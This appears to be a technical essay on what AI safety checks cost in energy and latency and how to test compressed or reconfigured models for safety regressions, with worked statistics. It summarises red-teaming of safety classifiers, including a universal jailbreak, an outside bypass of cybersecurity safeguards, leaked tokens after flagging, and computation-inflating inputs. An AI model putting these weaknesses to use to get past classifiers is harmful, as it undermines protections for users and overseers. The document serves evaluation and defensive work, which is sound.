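Safety checks also use time and energy. A common check is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that estimates how likely prompts and replies are to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the request or stops the reply.

### What a classifier costs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the reply after every token so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

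Testers competing for rewards spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, but none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to use. Anthropic then built a version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

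Both figures are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from the price of processing each token and did not measure energy. The 0.38 points correspond to 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says in its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that the increase was not statistically significant. The testers seeking a reward had attacked the prototype, not the version that uses less compute. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025, one participant found a method that worked on all eight questions.

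### The arithmetic of a two-stage cascade

Most requests are plainly harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of them wastes energy. In a cascade, a cheap first stage checks everything and passes only the suspicious cases to an expensive second stage. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per request, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *p* of requests, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *p* · *c*₂

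In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a cascade whose first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, 57% less than running the second stage on every request. The first stage accounts for 77% of that average, so even halving the share of traffic passed on, to 5%, would reduce it by only about 12%.

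A first stage that needs much less computation saves more. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activity, using learned weights. The guarded model already computes that activity to write its reply. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. With *c*₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, average computation falls from 0.43 to 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold reduction they report.

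The saving has a price in detection, because a cascade stops a harmful request only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags a share *d*₁ of harmful requests and the second flags a share *d*₂ of those it receives, the cascade detects

*d*₁ · *d*₂

Suppose the low-energy first stage of a cascade catches 95% of harmful requests and the second stage would catch 98% on its own. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 93.1%, which is 4.9 percentage points less than the second stage alone. Even in the best case, where the first stage misses every request that the second would have missed, the cascade catches only 95%.

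The remedy is to set a low threshold for the first stage, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check, whereas a missed case never reaches the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier tests. An operator who later raises the threshold to save energy lowers both *p* and *d*₁. The saving appears on the next bill, but routine measurements may never show the lost detection, because few real requests are harmful.

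A cascade also has a long tail of slow checks. Suppose the first check takes 20 milliseconds, the second takes 600, and 5.5% of requests go on to the second. The mean is then 53 milliseconds, but those requests take 620, so the p99 is nearly 12 times the mean.

### What the later classifiers achieved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The exchange classifier reads each reply together with its prompt, because some replies are recognisable as harmful only in context. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got substantially detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. The cost column gives each system's computation as a percentage of what the older type of classifier used.

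| System | Cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and better software alone reduced computation threefold, so cascading itself accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. With the rounded figures, the formula predicts a factor of 2.3.

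In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to computation for traffic to its Opus 4 model. This is plausible, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the uncertain figure of 0.38 points from 2025. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

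The final system may be more robust than the older classifiers, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too few to be sure. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The comparison with the two-stage cascade is even less certain, since the cascade's rate would have produced fewer than two. The evidence that computation fell is much stronger than the evidence that robustness rose. The result is still useful for energy policy, because nothing in the table suggests that the 40-fold reduction from the exchange classifier to the final system weakened the protection.

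### Checks that add energy but no delay

Response time is a poor measure of the energy a check uses. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) covers a system that processes encrypted text without decrypting it. A guard model, Llama Guard, ran on a second GPU while the main model wrote a 200-token reply. The guard always finished before the main model, so it added no delay, but it occupied about 140 gigabytes of memory on the second GPU and used that GPU's computing capacity. *SoK* (2025), a framework for comparing guards, measures their efficiency by how much they add to average response time and GPU memory use. An evaluator who measured only response time would have missed this guard's use of the second GPU.

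A check that uses very little arithmetic can still be slow. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), whose check also reads the guarded model's internal activity, warns that fetching the scores at the wrong moment can make a whole batch of requests wait far longer than the calculation takes. With the check fitted to the server's schedule, the measured overhead was 0.82% to 2.26% on a model with 122 billion weights. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports an added 2.3 milliseconds per token on a model with 8 billion weights, or about 1.2 seconds over a 512-token reply. That includes the time taken to copy each token and risk decision back to the host computer.

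PGuard can also report a score only once every few tokens, which saves time but delays when the system can stop a reply. With one score every 16 tokens, up to 15 more tokens of a harmful answer could reach the user before the system stops it. A similar delay occurred during tests of Anthropic's prototype, when a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

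A guard also takes longer when it generates more text. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that outputs a single token, allow or block. Its median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) checks an AI agent's actions and generates about 196 tokens per check, which takes 600 milliseconds. At 4.22 checks per task, this adds 2.5 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time. That share is small only because agent tasks are long, and a single check would double the response time of a chatbot that answers in 0.6 seconds.

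Some protections use extra energy before release rather than during operation. Kandakatla found in *The Trust Tax of Privacy and Robustness* that adversarial training took 4.07 times as much time and energy as ordinary training for the image classifier ResNet-18. The developer uses this extra energy once, whereas a safety classifier uses energy on every request. For the text model DistilBERT, the extra energy was negligible. Kandakatla suggests that the model's small size explains this, but DistilBERT has about six times as many weights as ResNet-18, so the result needs checking.

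### The cost of blocking harmless requests

Lowering a safety classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic did this deliberately with Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a larger "safety margin" than for any earlier model, meaning that the classifier blocks more requests that are probably harmless. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

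When Fable 5's classifier blocked a request, the system sent it to a less capable model, so the user got a lower-quality answer and the operator presumably paid to process the prompt again. At launch this happened to almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic rewrote the rules for permitted content and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed detections, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally blocks harmful requests, but it gives no rate, so readers cannot tell whether the classifier misses more of them than before.

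These changes also make it harder to choose a baseline. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that testing without the classifiers measures a model the public cannot use, but if they are included, the score can change whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

### When a late answer is a wrong answer

A slow safety check is only an annoyance in a chatbot, but delay is itself a hazard in a vehicle or robot because the surroundings change while the computer works. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) defines physical AI partly by continuous feedback between perceiving the world and acting on it.

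A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. Suppose it could just stop in front of an obstacle by braking at 8 metres per second squared. If the brakes engage 100 milliseconds later, the car still needs 3 metres to stop when it reaches the obstacle, so it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 3), or about 6.9 metres a second (25 kilometres an hour).

The relevant delay is the age of the observation the machine is acting on, which can be longer than the model's response time. Suppose a car's model takes *L* seconds to process each camera image and starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last. Each result describes an image that is already *L* seconds old, and the car relies on it until the next result arrives, so the observation's age runs from *L* to 2*L*. At 30 metres per second, a car with a 100-millisecond model has moved 3 to 6 metres since the image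 was taken, and a car with a 200-millisecond model has moved 6 to 12 metres. The slower model is safer only if its greater accuracy makes up for the extra delay.

In Xu, Ren and colleagues' simulated city, longer reasoning led to more collisions. Lowering the clock speed also makes computation take longer, so it can save energy but reduce safety, even if the outputs stay the same.

Averages are especially misleading for systems with deadlines. A robot that makes 30 decisions a second and misses 1% of its deadlines misses one about every three seconds. Late decisions may also come in clusters, since a crowded street takes more work to analyse than an empty one. Engineers therefore compare the deadline with the worst-case execution time, the longest that a computation can take. They also specify what the machine does if a result is late, because braking gently and repeating the last command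 have very different consequences.

Drawing more power heats a chip, and chips lower their clock speed when they get too hot, so a robot that meets its deadlines in a five-minute test may miss them after an hour. If the clock speed falls by 20%, a 100-millisecond computation limited by arithmetic speed takes 125 milliseconds. A configuration that uses less power can therefore meet deadlines more reliably, because it stays cool enough to keep its speed.

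### Inputs that raise the cost

Adaptive computation saves energy by doing less work on easy inputs. An early-exit network has small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers and stops as soon as one is confident enough. If 80% of inputs leave a 12-layer network after layer 4, the average input uses 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 layers, 53% fewer than the full network. Reasoning models similarly write more tokens for harder questions.

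The saving depends on the inputs, so anyone who supplies them can remove it. If no input leaves the network early, each one needs all 12 layers, which takes 2.1 times the expected computation, plus the computation wasted on the early classifiers. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey attacks that exploit this and report that a sustained attack can raise an adaptive system's computation close to that of a fixed one, and in some cases above it.

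Language models give an attacker more scope to waste computation, because a short prompt can produce a very long output. Gu and colleagues cite a case in which one harmless-looking prompt triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If a typical answer takes 500 tokens, an answer of 20,000 takes at least 40 times the decode work. Limits on the number or size of requests do not stop this, because the prompt is an ordinary size and the attacker does not need to send many. The final answer may also be correct, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

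A safety cascade also adapts its computation to the input. If every request looked suspicious, the average computation used by the cascade with a probe would rise from 0.055 to 1, an 18-fold increase. Even without an attacker, it might rise partway if a chemistry exam sent thousands of students to the same chatbot.

How much a larger amount of work matters depends on the rest of the system. If the affected stage normally takes a share *s* of the response time and an input makes it *a* times slower, the whole response takes

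1 − *s* + *s* · *a*

times as long. A fivefold slowdown in a stage that takes 10% of the time lengthens the response by 40%, which a system with enough slack can absorb. In a stage that takes 80% of the time, the same slowdown makes the response 4.2 times as long. On a shared server, the extra work also delays other users, most of all when the queue is already close to saturation. Gu and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for measuring only the slowdown in the model, because the same factor can be harmless in one system and catastrophic in another.

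### Fixed budgets and who pays for them

Gu and colleagues propose a work budget as a general defence, which is a fixed limit on how much a computationally intensive stage may process. It limits the computation that any input can trigger, including unforeseen attacks. With a limit of 4,000 output tokens, for instance, no request can use more than eight times the decode steps of a 500-token answer.

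A limit has to apply before the computation it is meant to reduce. An object detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes around each object and compares them in pairs to remove duplicates. In the worst case, doubling the number of boxes requires about four times as many comparisons. Limiting the number of boxes that enter this step limits the comparisons, but limiting the number of objects reported afterwards does not, because the comparisons have already taken place. Similarly, limiting the visible length of an answer does not reduce the computation used for hidden reasoning.

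Computation budgets that stop attacks can also cut off legitimate users with hard inputs, such as a long proof. A limit on candidate boxes could make a detector miss real pedestrians on the most crowded streets, where detecting them matters most. Gu and colleagues note that budgets reduce usefulness and fairness. A token limit, for example, gives less room to people who write in languages that need more tokens for the same text. An operator can estimate the loss from past traffic. If 2% of legitimate requests needed more than 4,000 tokens, a limit at that level would cut them off with little effect on average accuracy, even though they are likely to be the requests for which users most wanted a capable model.

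Safety checks also need limits on computation. Persona Guardrail's timings apply to checks limited to 4,096 tokens, which keeps very long inputs from slowing the checks on other users' requests. An operator who sets such a limit has to decide how to handle longer text. Checking only the first part leaves the rest unexamined, splitting the text requires several checks, and refusing it turns away people with long documents. The operator also has to decide what happens when a check misses its deadline. If the system releases the reply unchecked, unsafe replies can get through when it is overloaded, but if it withholds the reply, users whose checks are late get no answer.

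## Designing tests that reveal couplings

A deployed language model often runs with several changed settings, which different companies may have chosen. One company may train the model, another may compress it, and a third may write its instructions and choose its safety filter. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that such components can amplify, weaken or cancel each other's effects, and that tests of single components miss this. In their invented example, an employee having a moment of stress tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. One component adds recent messages about late-night work, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the system files a formal report.

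An evaluator who has tested each change separately can only add up the effects. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the independent project Chimeraforge, rates configurations this way. The report assumes that quantization and serving many requests at once affect safety independently, and acknowledges that no experiment has tested this.

### A test procedure

A test that can find couplings and interaction effects has five steps:

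1. List every setting that will differ from the current service.
2. Write down which measures each setting could affect, and how.
3. Fix a baseline.
4. Change the settings one at a time and in combination.
5. Measure every listed outcome in each configuration, with the same requests and under realistic load.

For a chatbot, the first two steps might produce this list:

| Change | Measures it could affect | How |
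|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Energy, latency, correctness, refusal | The GPU reads fewer bytes, but rounding alters the model |
| Shorter reasoning | Energy, latency, correctness, refusal | The model writes fewer tokens and checks less |
| Larger batches | Energy, latency, occasionally refusal | Requests share the reading of weights but slow each other down, and the order of additions changes |
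| Lower clock speed | Energy, latency, memory use | The GPU draws less power, but unfinished requests occupy memory for longer |
| Higher temperature | Correctness, refusal, energy, latency | The model picks different words, which can change the length of its answers |
| Cheaper safety check | Energy, latency, harmful replies that reach users | The check needs less computation but may miss more |

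The list should include unintended effects. For instance, temperature can change the length of a model's answers as well as its choice of words. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 shortened the average answer of a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-32B from 10,248 tokens to 7,325. The model got stuck in repetitive loops less often, and its accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%. Generating fewer tokens uses less decode energy, so an operator should measure energy when changing the temperature.

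Knowing how a setting works can also show in advance that two savings will not add up. Waseem and Hassan (2026), in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, studied models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. If a stage takes a share *σ* of the total time and a change makes it *s* times faster, the change saves a share of the total equal to

*σ* (1 − 1/*s*)

Suppose a model takes 100 milliseconds to run, 50 of them in the stage that generates the movements. Halving the number of steps in that stage saves 25 milliseconds. Compiling the stage's software instead cuts it from 50 milliseconds to 20, saving 30. Adding the two savings gives a predicted running time of 45 milliseconds, fast enough for a robot that needs a new movement every 50. But halving the steps after compiling saves only 10 milliseconds, so the model actually takes 60 and the robot misses its deadline.

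This calculation works only if the first change doesn't affect the speed-up *s* from the second. Waseem and Hassan point out that pruning input tokens changes the sizes of the matrices the GPU multiplies, which changes the speed-up from quantization. In such cases the operator has to measure the two changes together.

The baseline should be the configuration the operator would otherwise use. FastV saves time by removing image tokens that receive little attention from the model. To find them, it has to read attention values that the fastest attention software never stores. Waseem and Hassan found that removing half the tokens cut a robot model's time by 21.4% compared with slow attention software, but by only 6.9% compared with the fast software operators normally use.

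The test also has to run on the real service's hardware and at its load. In the same study, compiling one model made it faster on an H100 and slower on a small computer built for robots. The baseline can also drift. When Waseem and Hassan remeasured one GPU's baselines, the largest change was 5.3%, so an evaluator who ran all the baseline tests on Monday and the others on Tuesday could mistake that drift for a small saving. Alternating between configurations prevents this.

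A test that skips one of the listed outcomes can miss a serious failure. *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* (2026) describes a configuration that stored the KV cache in 8 bits in the simplest way. Its throughput was normal, but it answered none of 200 school mathematics questions correctly, compared with at least 76.5% for the 16-bit version. The scoring rule can also change the result. With 4-bit weights, accuracy fell by 4.5 points under a strict rule about answer format but rose by one point under a more flexible rule.

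### A worked example with two settings

Suppose an operator is considering 4-bit weights and shorter reasoning, and will accept a refusal rate up to five percentage points below the baseline. A test of all four combinations, which statisticians call a 2×2 factorial design, gives these refusal rates:

| | Full reasoning | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 95% | 92% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 78% |

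Tested alone, 4-bit weights cost two points and short reasoning costs three, so both changes pass. Adding the losses predicts a rate of 90% for the combination, which would also pass. The measured rate is 78%. The interaction is the difference between the measured and predicted rates:

78 − 93 − 92 + 95 = −12 points

One possible cause is that rounding makes the model slightly more likely to start complying. The model catches most of these mistakes when it reasons in full, but not when its reasoning is short.

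The operator also needs to know whether chance could explain the 12 points. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from testing only a sample of prompts. If each of the four cells uses *n* independent prompts and has a refusal rate *p*, the standard error of the interaction is

√(sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four cells)

With 400 prompts per cell, the standard error is √(0.358/400), or about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −18 to −6 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

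Interactions are harder to measure than the effects of single settings. A setting's main effect is its effect averaged over the other setting, so for 4-bit weights it is the average of −2 and −14, or −8 points. If each cell has a standard error of *s*, the interaction has a standard error of 2*s* because it is calculated by adding and subtracting all four cells. The main effect has a standard error of *s* because averaging halves the error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many prompts. With 400 prompts per cell, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 8 points and will often miss smaller ones.

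Whether an interaction exists can depend on whether the evaluator compares differences or ratios. In the study by El Kady and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used 0.278 kilowatt-hours on the full set of image questions, 0.320 with larger batches, 0.144 with half the questions and 0.162 with both changes. Halving the number of questions should also halve the extra energy that larger batches use. Multiplying the ratios accounts for this and predicts 0.166 for both changes, close to the measured value, while adding the differences predicts 0.186, which suggests an interaction. Ratios are usually the better choice for energy and time. In the refusal example, both methods indicate an interaction. The share of harmful requests not refused rises from 5% to 7% with one change and 8% with the other, so the ratios predict 11% for both, half the measured 22%.

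### Testing more than two settings

With *k* settings that each have two values, a full test needs 2^*k* cells, which is 64 for the six changes in the chatbot's list. The operator can test fewer cells by giving up information about effects that depend on many settings at once. The average result, six main effects and 15 pairwise interactions add up to 22 quantities to estimate. If interactions among four or more settings are negligible, 32 cells are enough to estimate all 22 separately, for example the cells in which an even number of settings differ from the baseline.

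Sixteen cells are too few to determine 22 numbers. At least some pairs of interactions would be indistinguishable. For example, a drop in refusal might come from combining 4-bit weights with short reasoning or from combining larger batches with a higher temperature, and the data could not show which.

The operator could instead test the baseline, the six single changes and the 15 pairs, which makes 22 cells, but each interaction would be estimated from only four of them. In the 32-cell design, every cell contributes to every estimate, so the standard error of an interaction is just over a third as large, with less than 50% more prompts. Each estimate is an average over the other settings, so an operator should still test the exact configuration intended for release.

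Writing down how each setting works can also shrink the test. A lower clock speed does not change the model's calculations, so the operator can leave it out of the refusal test, as long as that test uses the real service's batch sizes. Clock speed still belongs in the test of energy and latency. For the refusal test, sixteen cells are then enough to separate all the pairwise interactions among the remaining five settings.

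### Paired tests and controls

Giving every configuration the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because prompts that are hard for one version of a model tend to be hard for the others. Suppose the baseline refuses 380 of 400 harmful requests and the 4-bit copy refuses 372, with ten requests changing from refusal to compliance and two changing the other way. McNemar's test, which Kaya used, uses only these 12 changes. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. An evaluator who treated the results as two separate samples would calculate a probability of 23% and probably dismiss the difference.

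The same idea works for interactions. For each prompt, the evaluator adds and subtracts the four outcomes as in the worked example, then averages the results over the prompts. The standard error is usually smaller than with separate prompts. Several replies to one prompt do not count as several prompts. If the replies to each prompt always agree, four replies to each of 100 prompts give no more information about the refusal rate than one reply to each.

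A control is a change that should not affect the results. The simplest control is running the baseline twice, which shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. When Kaya repeated 100 requests with the same weights, each of two models reproduced its own text exactly, so the serving software did not cause the differences between copies. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the changed answers beyond the number that a restart, a different batch or different serving software would cause.

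An evaluator should report both the share of verdicts that changed and the net change in the rate of harmful replies. Kaya's 8-bit controls showed that counting changed answers is not enough. Even the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, which changed 18.5% of the verdicts when the reply was already begun, had the same overall rate of harmful replies as the original.

It also helps to include a change known to do harm. If a test cannot distinguish the original model from a copy with its refusals removed, as happened with the SafetyBench questions, a finding that quantization has no effect is weak evidence that it preserves safety.

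### Showing that little has changed

A test with too few prompts can miss a real change, so finding no significant difference does not show that nothing changed. Kaya built a 16-bit model with the same rounding errors as a 4-bit copy of the original model. The two should have behaved almost identically. On 150 prompts, the rate of harmful replies was 0.7 percentage points above the original's for the 16-bit model and 4.7 points above it for the 4-bit copy, but the sample was too small to show whether this gap was real. On all 562 prompts, the increases were 4.8 points for the 16-bit model and 6.2 points for the 4-bit copy.

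To show that a change is small, the evaluator chooses an equivalence margin, the largest acceptable difference, and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Kaya used a margin of five points and a 90% interval. With the reply already begun, the AI judge's labels gave an interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points for the change in 4-bit Llama, which is within the margin. Kaya's own labels of a smaller sample gave an interval from −9.1 to +10.7. Neither result is significant, but the second interval extends beyond the margin, so it doesn't show that any change was small.

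A difference can also be real and acceptable. In the paired example, the 90% interval for the two-point drop runs from about −3.4 to −0.6, which excludes zero but stays within a five-point margin.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, used a margin of three points to test whether a drafter can affect the safety of a model's replies. The experiment combined three pairs of models with two rules for accepting drafted tokens and, in one part, five draft lengths. Of 27 comparisons, 25 met the margin, and the other two showed a difference of exactly zero, which the formula could not handle. But Kadadekar also reports that the smallest change the study could reliably detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points for each pair of models, which is hard to reconcile with a three-point margin.

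Comparing the text of the replies gives more convincing evidence. Under the strict acceptance rule, 2,592 of 2,859 replies were identical with and without the drafter, and only ten of the rest received a different safety label, so the overall rate changed by at most 0.35 percentage points. Kadadekar also trained a drafter to prefer harmful replies, and in 4,006 comparisons it never changed the output. The result applies only at temperature zero and to the tested software. Another run, on a model with 70 billion weights, refused 83.9% of harmful requests, but Kadadekar does not count it as evidence because there was no matching run without a drafter.

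The acceptable change depends on the application, so El Kady and colleagues declined to set a margin. In a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, even a rise of three percentage points in the rate of harmful answers means 300 more of them a day. The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick one that the new configuration meets.

### Many comparisons

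Six settings have 15 possible pairwise interactions. If none of them existed, 15 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have a 54% chance of producing at least one. Testing several outcomes would raise that chance further.

Holm's correction limits this risk. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With 15 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on, and the evaluator stops at the first that fails. Kaya also tested 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B with a standard opening phrase and got a *p*-value of 0.047. The correction raised this to 0.14, too high to count as a finding.

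A stricter threshold also misses more real effects, and in a safety test a missed effect may do more harm than a false alarm. An operator can therefore treat uncorrected results as suspicions and retest them on new prompts. Kaya found two large changes on 200 disguised requests, one in Llama-3.2-3B and one in the opposite direction in Qwen3-4B. On 400 new requests, Llama's change persisted, but Qwen3-4B's shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant.

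### Effects that averages hide

Combining results from several models gives a larger sample, but opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose 4-bit weights lower one model's refusal rate from 90% to 80% and raise another's from 80% to 90%. With the same number of prompts for each, the combined rate is 85% before and after. A test of the combined data would show no change, although the first model now complies with twice as many harmful requests.

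In Kaya's study, across three models, 138 verdicts changed towards harm and 112 changed away from it, a split that chance could easily produce. For Qwen2.5-3B alone, the split was 68 to 33, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Averages over different types of question can also hide a problem. In El Kady and colleagues' test on social stereotypes, 4-bit weights lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 4.45 points overall, but by 9.1 points on questions that did not contain enough information to identify a person, and by much less on the others. A model is most likely to rely on a stereotype when the facts are missing, so the average understated the loss on the questions that mattered most.

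An evaluator should estimate each effect separately for every model, and for the main types of request, before averaging. There must be enough prompts for each of these estimates, not just for the overall average.

### A factorial study of precision and temperature

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) is the largest factorial study of quantization and safety described here. Prasad and Pal tested whether a model that is safe at 16 bits and temperature zero stays safe when an operator changes both settings. They ran nine models from six families at three levels of precision (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. The 161 configurations produced about 322,000 replies, or roughly 2,000 each. A panel of six AI models judged the replies.

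Using 4-bit weights left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, initially the weakest model, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. An average over all nine models would have obscured this rise, because 17.5 points in one model adds only about two points to the average. These results are more reassuring than Kadadekar's finding of large losses with AWQ.

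Higher temperatures mainly made vulnerable models much less consistent in whether they refused, even where the average success rate of attacks changed little. Prasad and Pal's measure of this instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1. Instability matters because attackers can retry. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Prasad and Pal therefore recommend that safety claims at high temperatures include how stable the decisions are over several replies.

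The two changes made each other slightly worse in some combinations, but not in general. Prasad and Pal's interaction index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where negative values mean that the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports a similar result from a smaller test of a different kind of compression. Of four models tested with heavily rounded caches, three lost refusals at temperature zero and the fourth remained safe. Repeating the test at temperature 0.6 with three random seeds changed the rate of lost refusals by less than five points in every model. Neither result is much evidence about other pairs of settings. Temperature changes which of the likely words a model picks, whereas shorter reasoning removes steps that might have corrected an error, so precision could interact strongly with reasoning effort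 and hardly at all with temperature.

### Reducing the cost

Operators can usually afford the computation needed to test this many configurations of a single model. With 400 prompts in each of 64 configurations and 500 tokens per reply, the model generates 12.8 million tokens, which takes about 3.6 kilowatt-hours at one joule per token. A service that answers a million requests a day with replies of the same length generates 500 million tokens, so the test equals less than 3% of one day's traffic. *SafetyRepro* (2026) covered 612 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt wording, temperature and scoring method in 1,764 rounds of inference, but it kept precision fixed at 4 bits, so it could not reveal how precision interacts with the other choices.

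Judging the replies can take far longer than generating them. A person who needs 30 seconds per reply would take over 200 hours to read all 25,600. A reply identical to the baseline's needs no second judgement, however. In Kadadekar's test of speculative decoding, skipping identical replies would have left only 267 of 2,859 to judge. This saves less work with quantization, which rewords most replies.

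The operator can also begin with only two cells, the baseline and the exact configuration planned for release. In the worked example, this comparison would have shown the drop from 95% to 78%, and the operator could then have tested each change separately to find the cause. But if the first comparison shows no loss, two effects may be cancelling out. The loss would then appear when someone reverses one of the changes, so every new combination needs its own test.

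Quick screening tests can help testers decide which configurations to test first. For example, Kadadekar's score for changes in the wording of refusals flagged all ten dangerous copies in that study, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 72%.

Text prediction checks, such as perplexity, are a weaker screen for safety than direct tests of refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested 11 models with up to 72 billion weights. Rounding the values in Mistral 7B's cache raised perplexity by only 3%, but the model lost 15.2% of its refusals. The study's direct test of refusals takes 35 minutes, so an operator can repeat it for each configuration under serious consideration.

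Shortening a direct test makes it less reliable. El Kady and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on five different selections of image questions. Accuracy typically varied between selections by 0.8 points with half the questions and by 2.9 points with about an eighth. An eighth of the questions would be enough to detect a loss of 15 points, but not to show that a loss was smaller than three.

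## Choosing a configuration and checking it in service

Suppose an operator has measured three configurations of a chatbot, with energy per request stated relative to the current service:

| Configuration | Energy | p99 latency | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current service) | 1.0 | 2.0 s | 95% |
| B | 0.6 | 2.2 s | 94% |
| C | 0.5 | 2.1 s | 80% |

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. A, B and C are all on it because A is the fastest and refuses the most harmful requests, C uses the least energy, and B uses less energy than A and refuses far more harmful requests than C.

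The front depends on which measures the operator includes. C dominates B if the operator compares only energy and latency. An operator who discarded dominated configurations before testing refusals would drop B without learning that it refuses almost as often as A.

### Weighted scores and hard limits

A weighted score turns the measures into one number. Adding the energy, half the latency and the share of harmful requests not refused, where lower is better, gives:

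- A: 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.05 = 2.05
- B: 0.6 + 1.1 + 0.06 = 1.76
- C: 0.5 + 1.05 + 0.20 = 1.75

C wins by 0.01. Weights are useful because they make the trade-off explicit, so other people can check it and object. In this score, ten percentage points of refusal count as much as a tenth of the current energy use. Suppose that each day the current service uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, at 10 cents each, and receives 1,000 harmful requests. Compared with B, C saves $10 a day and cuts p99 latency by 0.1 seconds, but complies with 140 more harmful requests a day. Few operators would accept that trade-off if they saw it written out. Raising the weight on refusals from 1 to above 1.07 makes B win.

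Some scores multiply the measures instead of adding them, so the score depends on the percentage change in each measure. Singh and colleagues multiply accuracy by throughput and divide by power and memory, with an exponent on each to set its importance. With this kind of score, the ranking can depend on whether the operator expresses safety as the share of harmful requests refused or the share not refused. Dividing the share refused by energy and latency gives 0.71 for B and 0.76 for C, which ranks C above B. Multiplying the share not refused by energy and latency, where lower is better, gives 0.08 for B and 0.21 for C, which ranks B above C. The rankings differ because moving from B's 94% refusal rate to C's 80% cuts refusals by only 15% but more than triples the number of harmful requests that get through.

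Hard limits avoid this problem because no energy saving can make up for C's lower refusal rate. If the operator requires a refusal rate of at least 93% and a p99 of at most 2.5 seconds, only A and B remain, and B uses less energy.

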